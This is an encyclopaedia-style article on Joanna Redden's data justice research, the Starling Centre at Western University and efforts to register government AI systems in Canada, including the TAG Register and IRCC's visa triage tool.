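# Joanna Redden and the Starling Centre for Just Technologies and Just Societies

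## Redden's research on data and government before the centre

The Starling Centre for Just Technologies and Just Societies is a research centre at Western University in London, Ontario, that studies how digital technologies affect people. Four professors in the university's Faculty of Information and Media Studies (FIMS) direct it as equals: Alissa Centivany, Alison Hearn, Joanna Redden and Luke Stark. Redden works on datafication, politics, governance and social justice (Western News, 2024). When the centre opened, she had already spent more than a decade researching how governments use data about their citizens.

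Redden studies systems like the Early Help Profiling System, which the council in Hackney, a London borough, tried out from 2015. The software, made by Xantura, combined public records on families and estimated which of them were at risk. Every month it sent council workers a report on the 20 families in most urgent need of support, as Dencik, Redden and colleagues explained in *The ‘golden view’* (2019). The report depended on datafication, which turns people's lives and conduct, such as a child's school attendance or a parent's unemployment, into data that institutions use to sort, predict or decide. The software is an automated decision system, meaning that it makes an administrative decision or helps an official to make one. An automated decision system need not use machine learning or make the final decision. The developers of Hackney's system stressed that it supported professional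 staff and did not replace them.

Data justice is the study of how collecting and using data about people affects social justice, meaning who gains, who is harmed and who decides. In Hackney, a researcher would ask whether poor families attract more suspicion because they use more public services and so leave more records, and whether a family can see its score and dispute it. In *Data justice*, a 2025 encyclopaedia-style chapter, Redden adds discrimination and the loss of due process to concerns about privacy. She declines to give the idea a fixed end goal, which keeps it open to the people affected. It also means that researchers can use data justice to question a system but have no agreed test for approving one.

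### Charting what governments do not publish

Redden took her doctorate at Goldsmiths, University of London, according to Western University's *Joanna Redden* profile. Her early work on data concerned the Canadian federal government, which then had no document showing where its departments used big data. Redden (2015), in *Big Data as System of Knowledge*, began to assemble one from interviews. She wrote to 18 federal departments and three agencies. Six of the 21 agreed to take part, two of them only in writing. Provincial officials were much easier to reach, and with them and a few private consultants she had completed 16 interviews by the time she wrote.

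Most of her interviewees thought the federal government was at an early stage, with the intelligence agencies far ahead of the rest, but she found systems already in use or in development. The border agency used predictive analytics to manage risk. The department responsible for Employment Insurance was building a system that compared several databases to find people it might have overpaid, and investigators then examined the files it flagged. The consultants who analysed social media for departments told her they worked in a grey area because no federal guidelines covered this work.

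Redden's larger argument was about what governments gave up as they turned to data analysis. Canada had recently abolished its mandatory long-form census, which recorded poverty and inequality in detail. People with little money or education leave fewer traces online, so a government that replaced the census with social media monitoring would know less about them and could ignore them more easily. Three consultants and one public servant shared her worry about exclusion. She also claimed that big data would strengthen neoliberal government (the spread of market thinking into public services), but this rests more on social theory than on what the interviewees reported. She called the chapter an early sketch.

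The refusals mattered as much as the answers because research that depends on officials' consent can go only as far as they allow. snurb.info's *When Data Are Compromised by Politics* (2015), a blog report of a conference talk by Redden, records her view that interviews were no longer enough and that researchers needed to observe daily work inside departments. Her 2018 article in the journal *Big Data & Society*, "Democratic governance in an age of datafication", took a different way around this limit. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) describes the article as combining freedom-of-information requests with counter-mapping.

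*Counter-mapping data science* describes counter-mapping as taking the map-making tools of government agencies and corporations and applying them from the bottom up. In research like Redden's, the map shows which public bodies use which data, and for what. The researcher asks officials what systems they run, requests records under access-to-information law, and combines the replies with audits, tenders and privacy reviews that mention a system. Each source makes up for a weakness in another. Officials can explain in an interview what a system is for, but they may decline to take part. A formal request legally obliges the public body to respond, but it can produce only records that exist and that someone recognises as covered by the request.

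According to Das and colleagues, the 2018 article and Redden's later studies all show that public-sector algorithms are hard to trace because documentation is fragmented, institutions are opaque and governments volunteer little information. If a map of these algorithms shows nothing for a department, the department may have no system, have no record of one, or be unwilling to discuss it.

### The Data Justice Lab

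The School of Journalism, Media and Cultural Studies at Cardiff University launched the Data Justice Lab in March 2017, with Redden, Lina Dencik and Arne Hintz as co-directors. Cardiff University's *Data Justice Lab launched* (2017) describes the lab's aim as researching the relationship between datafication and social justice. Dencik said at the time that whole communities might lose access to services or be wrongly targeted because of how institutions profile and sort them.

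Redden's role in the lab has since changed. The author's note to her 2018 Scientific American essay, *The Harm That Data Do*, lists her as co-director of the lab and an assistant professor at Western University. The university now calls her a co-founder of the lab. She has evidently stayed involved, since her 2025 chapter is written as a member of the lab and uses "we" when discussing its past studies and future plans. It is unclear whether she still co-directs it.

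The Data Harm Record has the simplest design of the lab's outputs. Redden, Jessica Brand and Vanesa Terzieva started it in 2017 and issued another version in 2020. It is a running log of published accounts of harm from algorithmic systems around the world. Redden told readers of Scientific American that the lab went through it to learn how systems go wrong and how citizens' groups respond. Data Advocacy for All's *Data Harm Record* page describes the record's purpose as promoting learning and inspiring joint work to redress and prevent harm. A log of this kind can establish that a harm has happened but not how common it is, and it omits injuries that no journalist or researcher has written up. Later researchers have organised the subject more systematically. *Sociotechnical Harms* (2022) reviewed the research literature to build a framework for use in impact assessments, and *A Collaborative,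 Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) includes political deepfakes and the water and energy use of data centres as harms.

### Data Scores as Governance

For its second large output, the lab searched for data systems itself. *Data Scores as Governance*, a November 2018 report by Dencik, Hintz, Redden and Harry Warne, applied the mapping approach to local government across the United Kingdom. The team sent 423 freedom-of-information requests to local authorities and their partner agencies, asking for the names and uses of their data systems, and had received 328 replies when Dencik and colleagues wrote up the work for a journal. They also chose six systems for case studies and interviewed 27 people, 17 in the public sector and ten in civil society groups. According to the lab's account in Bot Populi, it also published a list and map of the systems and an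 interactive online tool.

The replies identified 53 councils that used predictive analytics, but fewer of them scored individuals. The list includes general-purpose charting and mapping software such as Tableau and ArcGIS alongside systems that score children for risk of harm. Dencik and colleagues distinguish predictive analytics from what they call citizen scoring, the use of data to categorise, assess and predict the behaviour of people or populations. They also warn that councils had no common understanding of what counted as data analytics. Nineteen of the 53 councils used a form of scoring called "risk-based verification", in which software rates each claim for housing or council tax benefit and the rating determines how closely staff check it.

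Bristol's child welfare database combined 35 datasets on social issues, including domestic abuse, criminal records and mental health, and scored every young person in the city on their likelihood of becoming a victim of exploitation. Avon and Somerset Police ranked offenders and victims as high, medium or low risk. Manchester's council sought consent from the people in its database, while Hackney's did not because it believed asking would make the system less effective. In all six case studies, people who had been scored could not find out their score, learn how the system had produced it or question it.

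Council staff had serious reasons for wanting these systems. Central government had cut the funding of English local authorities by up to 60% since 2010, and several notorious deaths had followed agencies' failures to share what they knew about abuse. A manager in Camden, another London borough, spoke of getting "the golden view" of citizens. Yet many interviewees could not say what action the scores had led to, and councils said they lacked the money to evaluate the systems, so the benefits appear to have been as undocumented as the harms. Privacy International's *Data scoring in UK councils lacks consistency or oversight* describes the same lack of standard practice and notes that a few suppliers recur often, among them Experian, Xantura, Callcredit and Capita.

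### Learning from cancelled systems

Hackney gave up its family profiling system in 2019, and many other public bodies also dropped systems. These cancellations gave the lab another way to study how governments use data. Working systems are hard to see, but a cancelled one tends to leave court papers, audits and news stories, and it may reveal what went wrong. For *Automating Public Services*, a report produced with the charity Carnegie UK, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked for government systems that public bodies had paused or abandoned in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States, the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe. Between February and September 2020 they asked experts in each place for examples and searched media and official sources by keyword. They found 61: 33 in North America, ten in the United Kingdom, 11 elsewhere in Europe and seven in Australia and New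 Zealand. They then wrote 12 case studies on child welfare, fraud detection and policing in seven countries, not including Canada, and interviewed 23 people.

For each system the team recorded every factor that seemed to have contributed to the decision. Most had more than one.

| Factor in the decision to pause or cancel | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Agency's own doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
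| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern over privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems of procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company's decision to withdraw the system | 3 |

The most common reason was that officials doubted the system worked. Nine of the 19 cases of legal action were city councils passing ordinances against facial recognition or predictive policing. Redden and colleagues count only the other ten as legal challenges. Eight of these succeeded, one was still pending, and in the last the authority stopped the system before judicial review.

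The worst cases came from fraud detection. Australia's "robodebt" scheme ran for nearly four years and sent thousands of notices telling people on benefits to repay money they did not owe. For two years, Michigan used a system that wrongly accused unemployed people of fraud, and some of them went bankrupt or lost their homes. Both schemes made the accused prove their innocence, and both continued long after reviews, reporters and lawyers had exposed the errors. The German state of Baden-Württemberg was one of the better examples. It tested predictive policing for four years, brought in an independent reviewer and then decided against it.

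The report ends with ten recommendations for local and national government in the United Kingdom. The first two are public registers of automated systems and enough funding for regulators to investigate them. Redden and colleagues also want to shift the burden of proof, so that an agency must show that a system is safe and effective before using it, and must explain publicly how it has dealt with the failures of similar systems elsewhere. They call for impact assessments that take account of systemic injustice, legal review, more expertise in procurement, and public engagement, including a say over "no go" areas where people do not want automation at all. The last and vaguest recommendation is a "politics of care", which in practice means that officials should take their time, consult the communities affected and remain willing to refuse a system.

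The 61 cancellations cannot show how often automated systems fail, because nobody knew how many such systems governments were running. Robodebt was failing for years before the government cancelled it, and any system still in that condition in 2020 would be missing from the sample. The sample also includes 18 pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, in places where the police may never have used it. Agencies had already put 31 of the other 43 systems into use before dropping them, a higher proportion than the report's figure of "half".

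The search method probably skews the table of reasons as well. A team that looks for cancellations through the press and campaigners will find the ones they noticed and miss pilots that departments quietly shelved. Redden and colleagues concede that their list may not be exhaustive and that the influence of media coverage is hard to establish. The case studies are still good evidence of how particular systems did damage and how much effort it took to stop them, but the percentages describe publicised cancellations, not government automation in general.

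The missing denominator is also the best argument for the report's first recommendation. Redden's team later acted on it in Canada with the TAG Register, a public database of government AI. Official lists have limits, however. Das and colleagues later analysed the 409 systems in the Canadian government's own register and found that it contains little information about the human discretion, training and uncertainty involved in using them.

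## How the Starling Centre was founded, 2021 to 2024

The co-directors trace the centre to Big Data at the Margins, a series of public talks that they organised, mostly in 2021, with Tom Streeter and Nick Dyer-Witheford. In the series prospectus, the six organisers argued that research and policy on AI concentrated on big cities and economic centres. Scholars wrote about technology jobs in big cities, "smart cities" and the use of data to manage large urban populations. The organisers wanted to know how the same technologies affected people in smaller towns, and poor or marginalised people there. They took their inspiration from London, Ontario.

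They planned five two-day events, mostly at off-campus venues such as Museum London, with panels for the public and workshops for students, activists and policymakers. The talks became webinars, presumably because of the pandemic, and covered social benefits, facial recognition in policing, platform work, the right to repair and Indigenous data sovereignty.

The "margins" were as often economic as geographic. Big Data at the Margins listed an extra event in April 2021 with two speakers. Rob Aitken researched credit scoring for people too poor to have an ordinary credit record, and Susanne Soederberg studied the privatisation of social housing in European cities such as Berlin and Dublin. This breadth let the organisers include more people but made it harder to say whether AI affects small towns differently from big cities.

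The first webinar, "Digital Care and Cruelty", was close to Redden's own research. According to Big Data at the Margins' announcement, *Digital Care & Cruelty*, Canadian city governments short of money were increasingly letting private software companies decide who could receive housing, health care or other social services. The software might get help to some applicants sooner, but its workings were hidden and could contain unacknowledged biases, so people it turned down had no way to challenge the decision. Redden had found much the same in British councils. However, the announcement named no Canadian town or product and gave no figures for the increase in outsourcing.

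In January 2022, Redden hosted the last webinar, which was about Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim of Indigenous peoples to control data about themselves. Her guests included Jonathan Dewar, head of the First Nations Information Governance Centre. Canada had committed to the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights, but the organisers pointed out that carrying it out still depended on data from state agencies, charities and companies. They argued that these bodies treat Indigenous groups as "populations" to measure rather than as peoples with a claim to their own information. Advocates of data sovereignty therefore want to change what data is collected, as well as hold the existing records. Most of Redden's earlier work was about what governments do with data once they have it.

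The organisers also promised a scholarly publication, a video archive and a website of resources. They posted videos of the webinars, but the series' news page has no notice of the publication.

### The launch and the four directors

The centre's name was already in use in April 2024, six months before the formal launch. Redden told Western News that discussions of technology tend to disconnect it from the natural world, and that the directors wanted a name suggesting "constantly shifting movements, connections and tactics". Starlings fly in large, leaderless flocks that keep changing shape.

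The launch began in the first week of October 2024 at Museum London. Desmond Cole, a Canadian journalist and activist, gave the keynote on Canadian police's growing use of facial recognition and surveillance technology. A day of panels followed, with speakers including Branka Marijan of the peace research organisation Project Ploughshares and Louise Hisayasu of Tactical Tech, a non-governmental organisation in Berlin. The published accounts are mostly announcements, so they don't describe Cole's argument.

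Tactical Tech also supplied the Glass Room, an interactive exhibition on data and privacy. At its "Data Detox Bar", visitors could learn practical steps to take more control of their online lives. The exhibition ran in a downtown gallery until 20 October. Western News dates the opening to 30 September, while Satellite Project Space's *The Glass Room* (2024) dates it to 2 October. Redden described the exhibition's highlights to the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. All the events were free.

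The directors acknowledge that it is unusual for four people to run a research centre as equals. Centivany said they saw each other as equals and wanted the structure to reflect that, and Stark said the centre's organisation should embody its values. The directors have said less about practical matters, such as how they settle disagreements. The arrangement means that outsiders cannot treat one director's opinion as the centre's position.

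Centivany, who has a law degree and a doctorate in information, studies technology law and the right to repair. Richardson (2022) recounts in *Resisting the Inevitable Through Repair* that Centivany's interest began with a news story about John Deere tractors. The company had installed software codes that farmers needed for repairs but could not get. Farmers had to pay the company to do the work until Ukrainian hackers posted the codes on the dark web. Such codes are digital locks, which Canada's Copyright Act has protected since 2012. Parliament intended to protect music and other creative works, but manufacturers now put digital locks in appliances, cars and medical equipment.

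Within a week of the launch, Centivany (2024), in *Proposed Amendments to the Copyright Act*, urged a Senate committee to support two bills that would let people break digital locks to repair products or make them work together. She called the bills critical but modest, because copyright is only one of many obstacles to repair. Manufacturers also glue parts together, withhold manuals and encourage customers to replace what they own. She answered opponents who said the bills would harm innovation by arguing that working out what is wrong with something and fixing it is itself innovative. This is a fair point about repairers, but it doesn't address whether manufacturers would invest less if they lost control of repairs. The National Farmers Union, announcing a talk by Centivany, said that changes to the Copyright and Competition Acts had made a substantial right to repair more achievable. Her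 subject is related to Redden's, since a farmer locked out of a tractor's software and a claimant who cannot see a risk score both depend on a system they are not allowed to inspect.

Hearn studies digital media and emerging forms of work. Big Data at the Margins covered this subject in a webinar on "digital piece work", the short, low-paid jobs that people find through platforms such as Uber and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The organisers argued that women, young people, migrants, Indigenous people and people of colour do most of this work, and that the platforms praise them as "entrepreneurs" while resisting their attempts to form unions. Dyer-Witheford hosted the webinar. Since then, the centre's public programme appears to have covered Hearn's field less than repair or data.

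### Stark on faces, emotions and prediction

In *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, Stark (2019) argued that governments should treat facial recognition as a hazard, banning most uses and tightly controlling the rest. The software finds patterns in the image of a face, turns them into numbers and compares these with a database. Stark objected to this process itself because he thought it helps to sort people into races, whatever the designers intend. Other researchers had shown that commercial systems often failed to recognise darker-skinned women, but Stark thought that even a system without errors would be discriminatory. He also saw little benefit in the technology, because there are other ways to confirm who someone is. He was open to strictly regulated devices that help people with impaired vision.

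This argument is weakest where it moves from measurement to race. A phone can check whether a face matches its owner's without assigning the owner to a racial group, and engineers could reduce the uneven error rates. Stark relies on theorists such as Simone Browne and Michel Foucault for his claim that the measuring itself does harm. He is more persuasive when he weighs the danger of the technology in police hands against its meagre benefits elsewhere. But The Ploughshares Monitor's *The “plutonium of AI”* (2019), which discussed Stark's essay, noted that others wanted regulation without a ban, so that police could, for example, use the software to find a missing child.

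Stark has made a related case against software that is supposed to detect emotions. Alexandrine Royer summarised his paper with Jesse Hoey on the subject for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). Developers track signals such as facial expression, gait and heart rate, and treat them as evidence of what a person feels. One theory that would justify this is the psychologist Paul Ekman's, developed in the 1970s, that each basic emotion has universal bodily signs. Stark and Hoey object that developers are confusing affect, roughly the body's response, with emotion. A racing heart, for example, may come from fear or from climbing stairs.

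Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, extended the criticism to any software that infers people's character, abilities or prospects from their bodies or behaviour. They compare such software to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces, and want American lawmakers to abolish it. Their proposals include declaring these products inherently unfair and deceptive. Their claim that these systems predict no better than "random number generators or hand-coded scoring" is too sweeping, because one study they cite reported that a neural network was more accurate than people at guessing sexual orientation from photographs. That result does not show that faces reveal sexual orientation, since the software may have relied on grooming or pose.

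Stark's and Redden's work overlaps on risk scores. Stark (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the conjectural sciences*, described much machine learning as "automated conjecture", which works back from data to a plausible explanation that people then mistake for reliable truth. Hackney's family profiling system fits this description well.

The two differ more on remedies. Redden and colleagues put public registers first, but also allowed for refusing a system. Stark and Hutson think that procedures for fairness, accountability and transparency do little about physiognomic AI. Stark told the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute that "no technical fix will do" where a system's inferences are conceptually faulty, though he called himself "a huge fan" of AI in the limited cases where it is appropriate. A family can learn from a register that a score exists, but if the score has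 no sound basis, they need the agency to stop using it.

### What the centre has done since

At the launch, the directors said they wanted to research the effects of digital technologies on everyday users, educate the public and influence policy. Hearn told Western University's alumni magazine that they also hoped to make the technologies "more transparent and accountable". Redden wanted policymakers to respond to people's views as well as hear them.

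Public education is the centre's best-documented work. In September 2025 the centre held a reception for faculty and students and screened a film by Myrna Moretti, a postdoctoral associate in FIMS, according to FIMS Graduate Library's *Starling Centre Welcome Reception & Screening* (2025). GRACE (2025), which the University of Toronto researcher Shion Guha co-directs, reported that the Glass Room opened at London Public Library the next day for a planned four months. The centre and the library marked the opening with a public talk by Guha on predictive risk models.

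Starling Centre's *AI Won't Fix Our Social Problems* (2025) sets out Guha's argument that a model can look accurate without predicting harm. Developers in child welfare often train a model on stand-ins for harm, such as earlier investigations or hotline calls. Families whom an agency already watches have more of these records, so the model gives them higher scores. The agency then investigates them more, and the new investigations appear to confirm the predictions. Guha proposed that agencies instead predict need and eligibility for services, and that practitioners and affected communities help audit the models. He drew mainly on cases from child welfare, and extended the argument to criminal justice, homelessness services and immigration. Of the centre's known events, this talk comes closest to combining Redden's subject with Stark's.

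The centre's role in policy work is harder to establish. Librarianship.ca's *Western FIMS launches Starling Centre for Just Technologies and Just Societies* (2024) announced that the centre would host the first Canadian Repair Convention that October. A federal official, a member of Ontario's legislature and a London city councillor joined the convention's policy roundtable. But the convention's own recap lists Centivany and Anthony Rosborough of Dalhousie University as co-organisers and leaves out the centre. The second convention drew more than eighty people to Dalhousie in May 2026, according to Dalhousie University's *Who gets to fix what?* (2026). Centivany again co-chaired it, but a federal research council funded it, and the Canadian Repair Convention names only Dalhousie institutes as its other backers. Redden spoke on a panel with her Western colleague Jacquie Burkell at a national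 science policy conference in November 2025, but WesternU Research (2025) did not present the panel as the centre's.

The centre has a website and a Bluesky account, where it lists data justice, the right to repair and public education among its interests and calls itself "Anti-Technofascist". In December 2025 the account mostly shared other people's news and commentary, on subjects from data centres to Australia's social media ban for children under 16 (Starling Centre, 2025). Little else about the centre is on the public record. As of late 2026, the record includes no readily traceable research report in the centre's own name, and no budget or staff list. The known research grants belong to the directors' own projects, so it is unclear how much money the centre has or whether it employs anyone.

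## Counting AI in Canadian government, 2022 to 2026

The research most closely tied to the centre appeared six months before its launch. In April 2024 Redden and four colleagues, Sananda Sahoo, Effie Sapuridis, Janet Allen and JP Mann, published the Canadian Tracking Automated Governance (TAG) Register. The register is best described as the work of her team, though sources credit it differently. Toronto Metropolitan University's *New Research Reveals AI in Nearly 300 Canadian Federal Government Projects* (2024) calls all five "Starling Centre researchers", and Das and colleagues also credit the register to the centre, while The Canadian Press, a news agency, credited Redden.

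They made it with the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, as Redden and Fenwick McKelvey of Concordia University explained in Western News. The charity already ran a Tracking Automated Government register, which listed 41 tools at its launch in February 2023 and 55 by that October. Public Law Project (2023) pointed out at the launch that the British government's own transparency scheme had explained only six tools. Users can look up a public authority and find out how its tools work, which factors they rely on and what is known about their unequal effects. The register also flags tools that have had no data protection or equality assessment. The charity wanted lawyers and affected people to be able to challenge automated decisions, which they cannot do if they don't know a system exists.

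The Canadian register has nearly the same name as the British one but a wider scope. The British register mainly covers tools that make or inform decisions in sensitive areas such as policing, benefits and immigration, while Redden's team also listed software that tracks invasive plants. Canada's larger total therefore does not mean that its government uses more AI than Britain's.

### Assembling the TAG Register

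Redden spent two years compiling the data, with some assistance, according to *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*, a Canadian Press report carried by CTV News. She used news reports, documents tabled in Parliament and access-to-information requests, much as she had in her earlier counter-mapping. According to one tabled document, from January 2023, the border agency was developing an algorithm to detect guns in X-rays of mail, and the foreign ministry was experimenting with AI-generated briefing notes. When the Canadian Press asked for an update on these projects, the ministry did not respond and the border agency declined to give one.

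The register's entries identify the public body and what it used the tool for, and some also name the supplier. The Logic picked out a pilot project in which the Public Health Agency used software from Advanced Symbolics, an Ottawa company, to look for signs of suicide in "hot spots" across the country. The agency told the Canadian Press that it had dropped the project, partly because of the cost. Redden said that the available information often doesn't show when or why a public body introduced a system, whether the system is still in place, what data it uses or whether it has had problems.

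By 10 April 2024 the team had listed 303 tools. The Canada Revenue Agency had software that predicts how a court would rule in a tax case. The Office of the Superintendent of Bankruptcy used AI to flag unusual insolvency filings for its analysts to check. Until March 2021 the Department of National Defence had used AI to shortlist job candidates and assess their personalities. Other entries covered voice commands on warships and the detection of marine mammals in aerial images. Because the total counts every tool equally, it is a poor guide to how much AI affects people's lives.

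Federal bodies used 95 per cent of the tools, or about 288. This is probably due in large part to the team's sources, since documents tabled in the federal Parliament mainly concern federal bodies. Canada's provinces run health, education and welfare, so the register probably has the least information on the services Redden had studied most closely. In Britain, she had found some of the most troubling systems in child welfare, benefits and local policing.

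### The directive and its 18 assessments

The federal government already had its own disclosure rule. In 2019 the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets management policy for federal departments, introduced the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. A department that wants to use a system covered by the directive must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system and its likely effects. The answers set the system's impact level, which determines what the department must do to reduce the risks. In April 2024, the government's public list had 18 assessments.

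The Canadian Press asked why that number was so much smaller than 303. A spokesperson replied that the directive covered only uses of AI "with direct impact on individuals or businesses", and that many federal applications had none. That answer is fair for software that counts whales, but less satisfying for tools that select which people officials will look at. *Uses of technology across the department*, a web page of Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), says that a tool needs no assessment if it neither makes nor recommends an administrative decision about a client. Software that only sets the order in which officials read files can fall outside the directive, even though it may affect how long people wait.

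The two lists also overlap less than the comparison suggests. Das and colleagues cite a figure of 4 per cent of the 303 tools, or about 12, as having a published assessment. Some of the other assessments may concern automation without AI, since the directive applies regardless of the technology. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question from a member of Parliament, lists seven assessments published by the department and marks three of the systems as not using AI. Those seven made up more than a third of the 18 assessments on the government's list the following April.

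Redden also concluded from the total that AIDA, the AI bill then before Parliament, was flawed because it would not apply to most government uses of AI.

### Following the visa triage tool

IRCC's software for sorting visitor visa applications is one of the better documented federal systems. The TAG Register drew wider attention to it in 2024, when the department confirmed to the Canadian Press that two pilot projects from 2018 had become permanent and said it used AI to "sort applications and determine positive eligibility".

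IRCC had published the impact assessment two years earlier, on 21 January 2022. Three days later, it announced that it would extend the tool, then used for applications from China and India, to all applications made outside Canada. The assessment rated the tool's impact as moderate, the second of four levels. The department had used the tool since 2018 and, according to IRCC (2022), had already processed more than a million applications with it. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) comes with a 2018 peer review by the National Research Council, but the department notes that the review does not cover everything in the later directive.

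IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains the process, using the similar tool for visitor records as its example:

1. The tool picks out the applications that need a full review and sends them to an officer.
2. It sorts the rest by complexity and sends the complex ones to an officer too.
3. It approves the eligibility of the routine ones. For visas, these include some applications from people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years.
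4. An officer checks whether each of these applicants is admissible, which covers security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. The officer can overturn the tool's finding on eligibility.

Officers wrote some of the rules, and machine learning produced others from the department's past decisions. Staff review every rule before the tool uses it, and the tool cannot change its rules by itself. The department keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud.

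IRCC has insisted since 2022 that the tool never refuses an application or recommends a refusal, and it repeated this in its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. This is a safeguard against automatic refusal, but applicants sorted into the slower group are still at a disadvantage. The department has found that it can assess routine files 87 per cent faster with the tool. If officers used to approve some kinds of applicant more readily than others, rules drawn from their decisions could give those applicants the faster route.

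The department reviews the rules for discriminatory effects. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), it also sends some of the files selected for automatic approval to officers for a full review. That check can catch files the tool wrongly selected, but not those it wrongly left in the slower group. IRCC trains its officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

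IRCC's descriptions of its software are not entirely consistent. Its 2026 briefing denies that it uses "intelligent automation", which it defines as AI that learns and makes decisions, but also says that the visa models approve eligibility. The department's website says some of the models' rules come from machine learning. CIC News' *Canada’s immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy* reports that the strategy classes triage as an "everyday" task outside decision-making. That may be true of assigning files to officers, but the visa tool also approves part of an application.

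According to the TAG Register, IRCC used AI to review study permit applications, but the department's own table describes study permit triage as running only on rules that officers wrote. The table also includes the system for electronic travel authorizations, which can give some applicants final approval without an officer. That system has no impact assessment because IRCC built it before assessments were required. Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools leads lawyers* reports that this kind of uncertainty led immigration lawyers to set up a monitoring organisation.

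The Federal AI Register, the government's list of its AI systems, adds little to this kind of account. It has fields for a system's purpose, main users, developer, status, data sources and expected results. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Teresa Scassa suggested adding links to impact assessments and a note of where human oversight occurs. Without them, anyone who wants to know whether an officer can overrule the visa tool has to find the department's web pages.

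### The government's own register

In September 2025, Treasury Board official Kara Beckles said the government had no "full and complete list" of its AI, according to CFJC Today's *Ottawa drafting public registry of AI projects as tech spreads through government* (2025). The Treasury Board Secretariat published the first version of the Federal AI Register on 28 November. It covers more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, from early research to tools in daily use, and leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) describes it as a way to build public trust and help departments avoid duplicating each other's work.

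The Government of Canada (2025) calls this version a "minimum viable product", an early release for gathering feedback, and warns that some entries are incomplete. Officials compiled it from impact assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and existing inventories, then asked departments to verify the data. Redden had used some of the same material.

No traceable source shows that the TAG Register influenced the federal one, and this resemblance is not evidence that it did. The government had committed to a register in its AI strategy for the public service. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2025) records that officials looked for good practice in research, multilateral organisations and other jurisdictions, but it does not name the TAG Register. The Canadian Press mentioned Redden's database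 in September 2025 as an earlier attempt to collect such data, but did not credit it with any effect. The secretariat knew of the database, because its spokesperson had answered questions about it in 2024.

Redden and McKelvey had asked for an independent public authority with its own resources to maintain a register, and noted that advocates wanted entries to include audit results and the variables a system uses. Instead, the secretariat runs the federal register as part of a strategy to spread AI through the public service.

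### What the 409 entries leave out

Das and three colleagues, including Shion Guha, who gave the centre's talk on predictive risk models in 2025, examined all 409 entries. They counted the systems by user, institution, status, supplier and use of personal data. Das then labelled recurring themes in the written descriptions and refined the labels with the other three, using a framework that divides government algorithms into the software, the surrounding bureaucracy and the judgement of staff. The team treated repeated omissions as findings and called them "bureaucratic silences".

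About 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees. The paper's abstract describes these as deployed internally, which is too strong, because 44 per cent of all the entries are still in development and only 39 per cent are in production. Systems used internally can still affect the public. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, helps staff flag high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers interpret a flag, so a reader cannot tell whether a flag is a suggestion or triggers a mandatory check.

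Many entries leave out the same kinds of information. Almost a quarter do not specify the system's data practices. Descriptions focus on speed and reduced workload rather than training or possible mistakes. Few entries show a completed impact assessment. The register gives more detail about suppliers. Departments built 43 per cent of the systems themselves and bought 38 per cent from outside vendors, with Microsoft accounting for 46 systems.

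Das and colleagues also looked for Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that immigration officers use to view applications, and did not find it under that name. They argue that the government's definition of AI determines which software it has to answer for. IRCC replies to such criticism that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* recounts one case, *Haghshenas*, in which a judge rejected the claim that Chinook had helped to decide a work permit refusal, because the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision. If the department is right, Chinook does not belong in a list of AI, but software can shape how an officer reads a file without being AI. IRCC itself lists an assessment as "in progress" for a tool that matches Chinook's description.

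The authors acknowledge that they studied what departments wrote, and could not observe undocumented systems or how staff work in practice. They also call their coding interpretive, and they did not calculate how often separate coders would have agreed. Another problem is that they read meaning into the gaps in a rough first draft. Some gaps may reflect a choice about what the public should know, but others may exist only because officials copied old records that lacked the information. A later version would help separate the two, since departments would have had time to fill the gaps.

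### Why 303 and 409 do not measure growth

Redden's team and the secretariat counted different things in different ways, so the increase of a third between their totals, 19 months apart, is not a reliable measure of growth.

| | TAG Register, April 2024 | Federal AI Register, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 303 | 409 |
| Compiled from | News, parliamentary documents and access requests | Existing government records, which departments then verified |
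| Coverage | 95% federal | Federal only, 42 institutions |
| Status of systems | Often unknown; some had ended | 44% in development, 39% in production |
| Likely to miss | Systems with no public trace | AI in low-risk commercial products; systems that existing records omit |

A system that departments had not disclosed in 2024 could appear as new in 2025 even if it was decades old. The federal register includes systems that date back to 1994. It also depends on what departments chose to report, and only some volunteered their pilot projects. There are more than 200 federal departments and agencies, and the register does not show whether those missing from it use no AI or use AI that isn't listed. To measure growth, a researcher would have to match the two lists system by system and find out when each system started, which Redden often could not do.

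Government use of AI probably grew. Officials said in 2025 that they were seeing much more activity, and Das and colleagues found an increase since 2022 in the federal register. That increase may be partly due to better records for recent systems.

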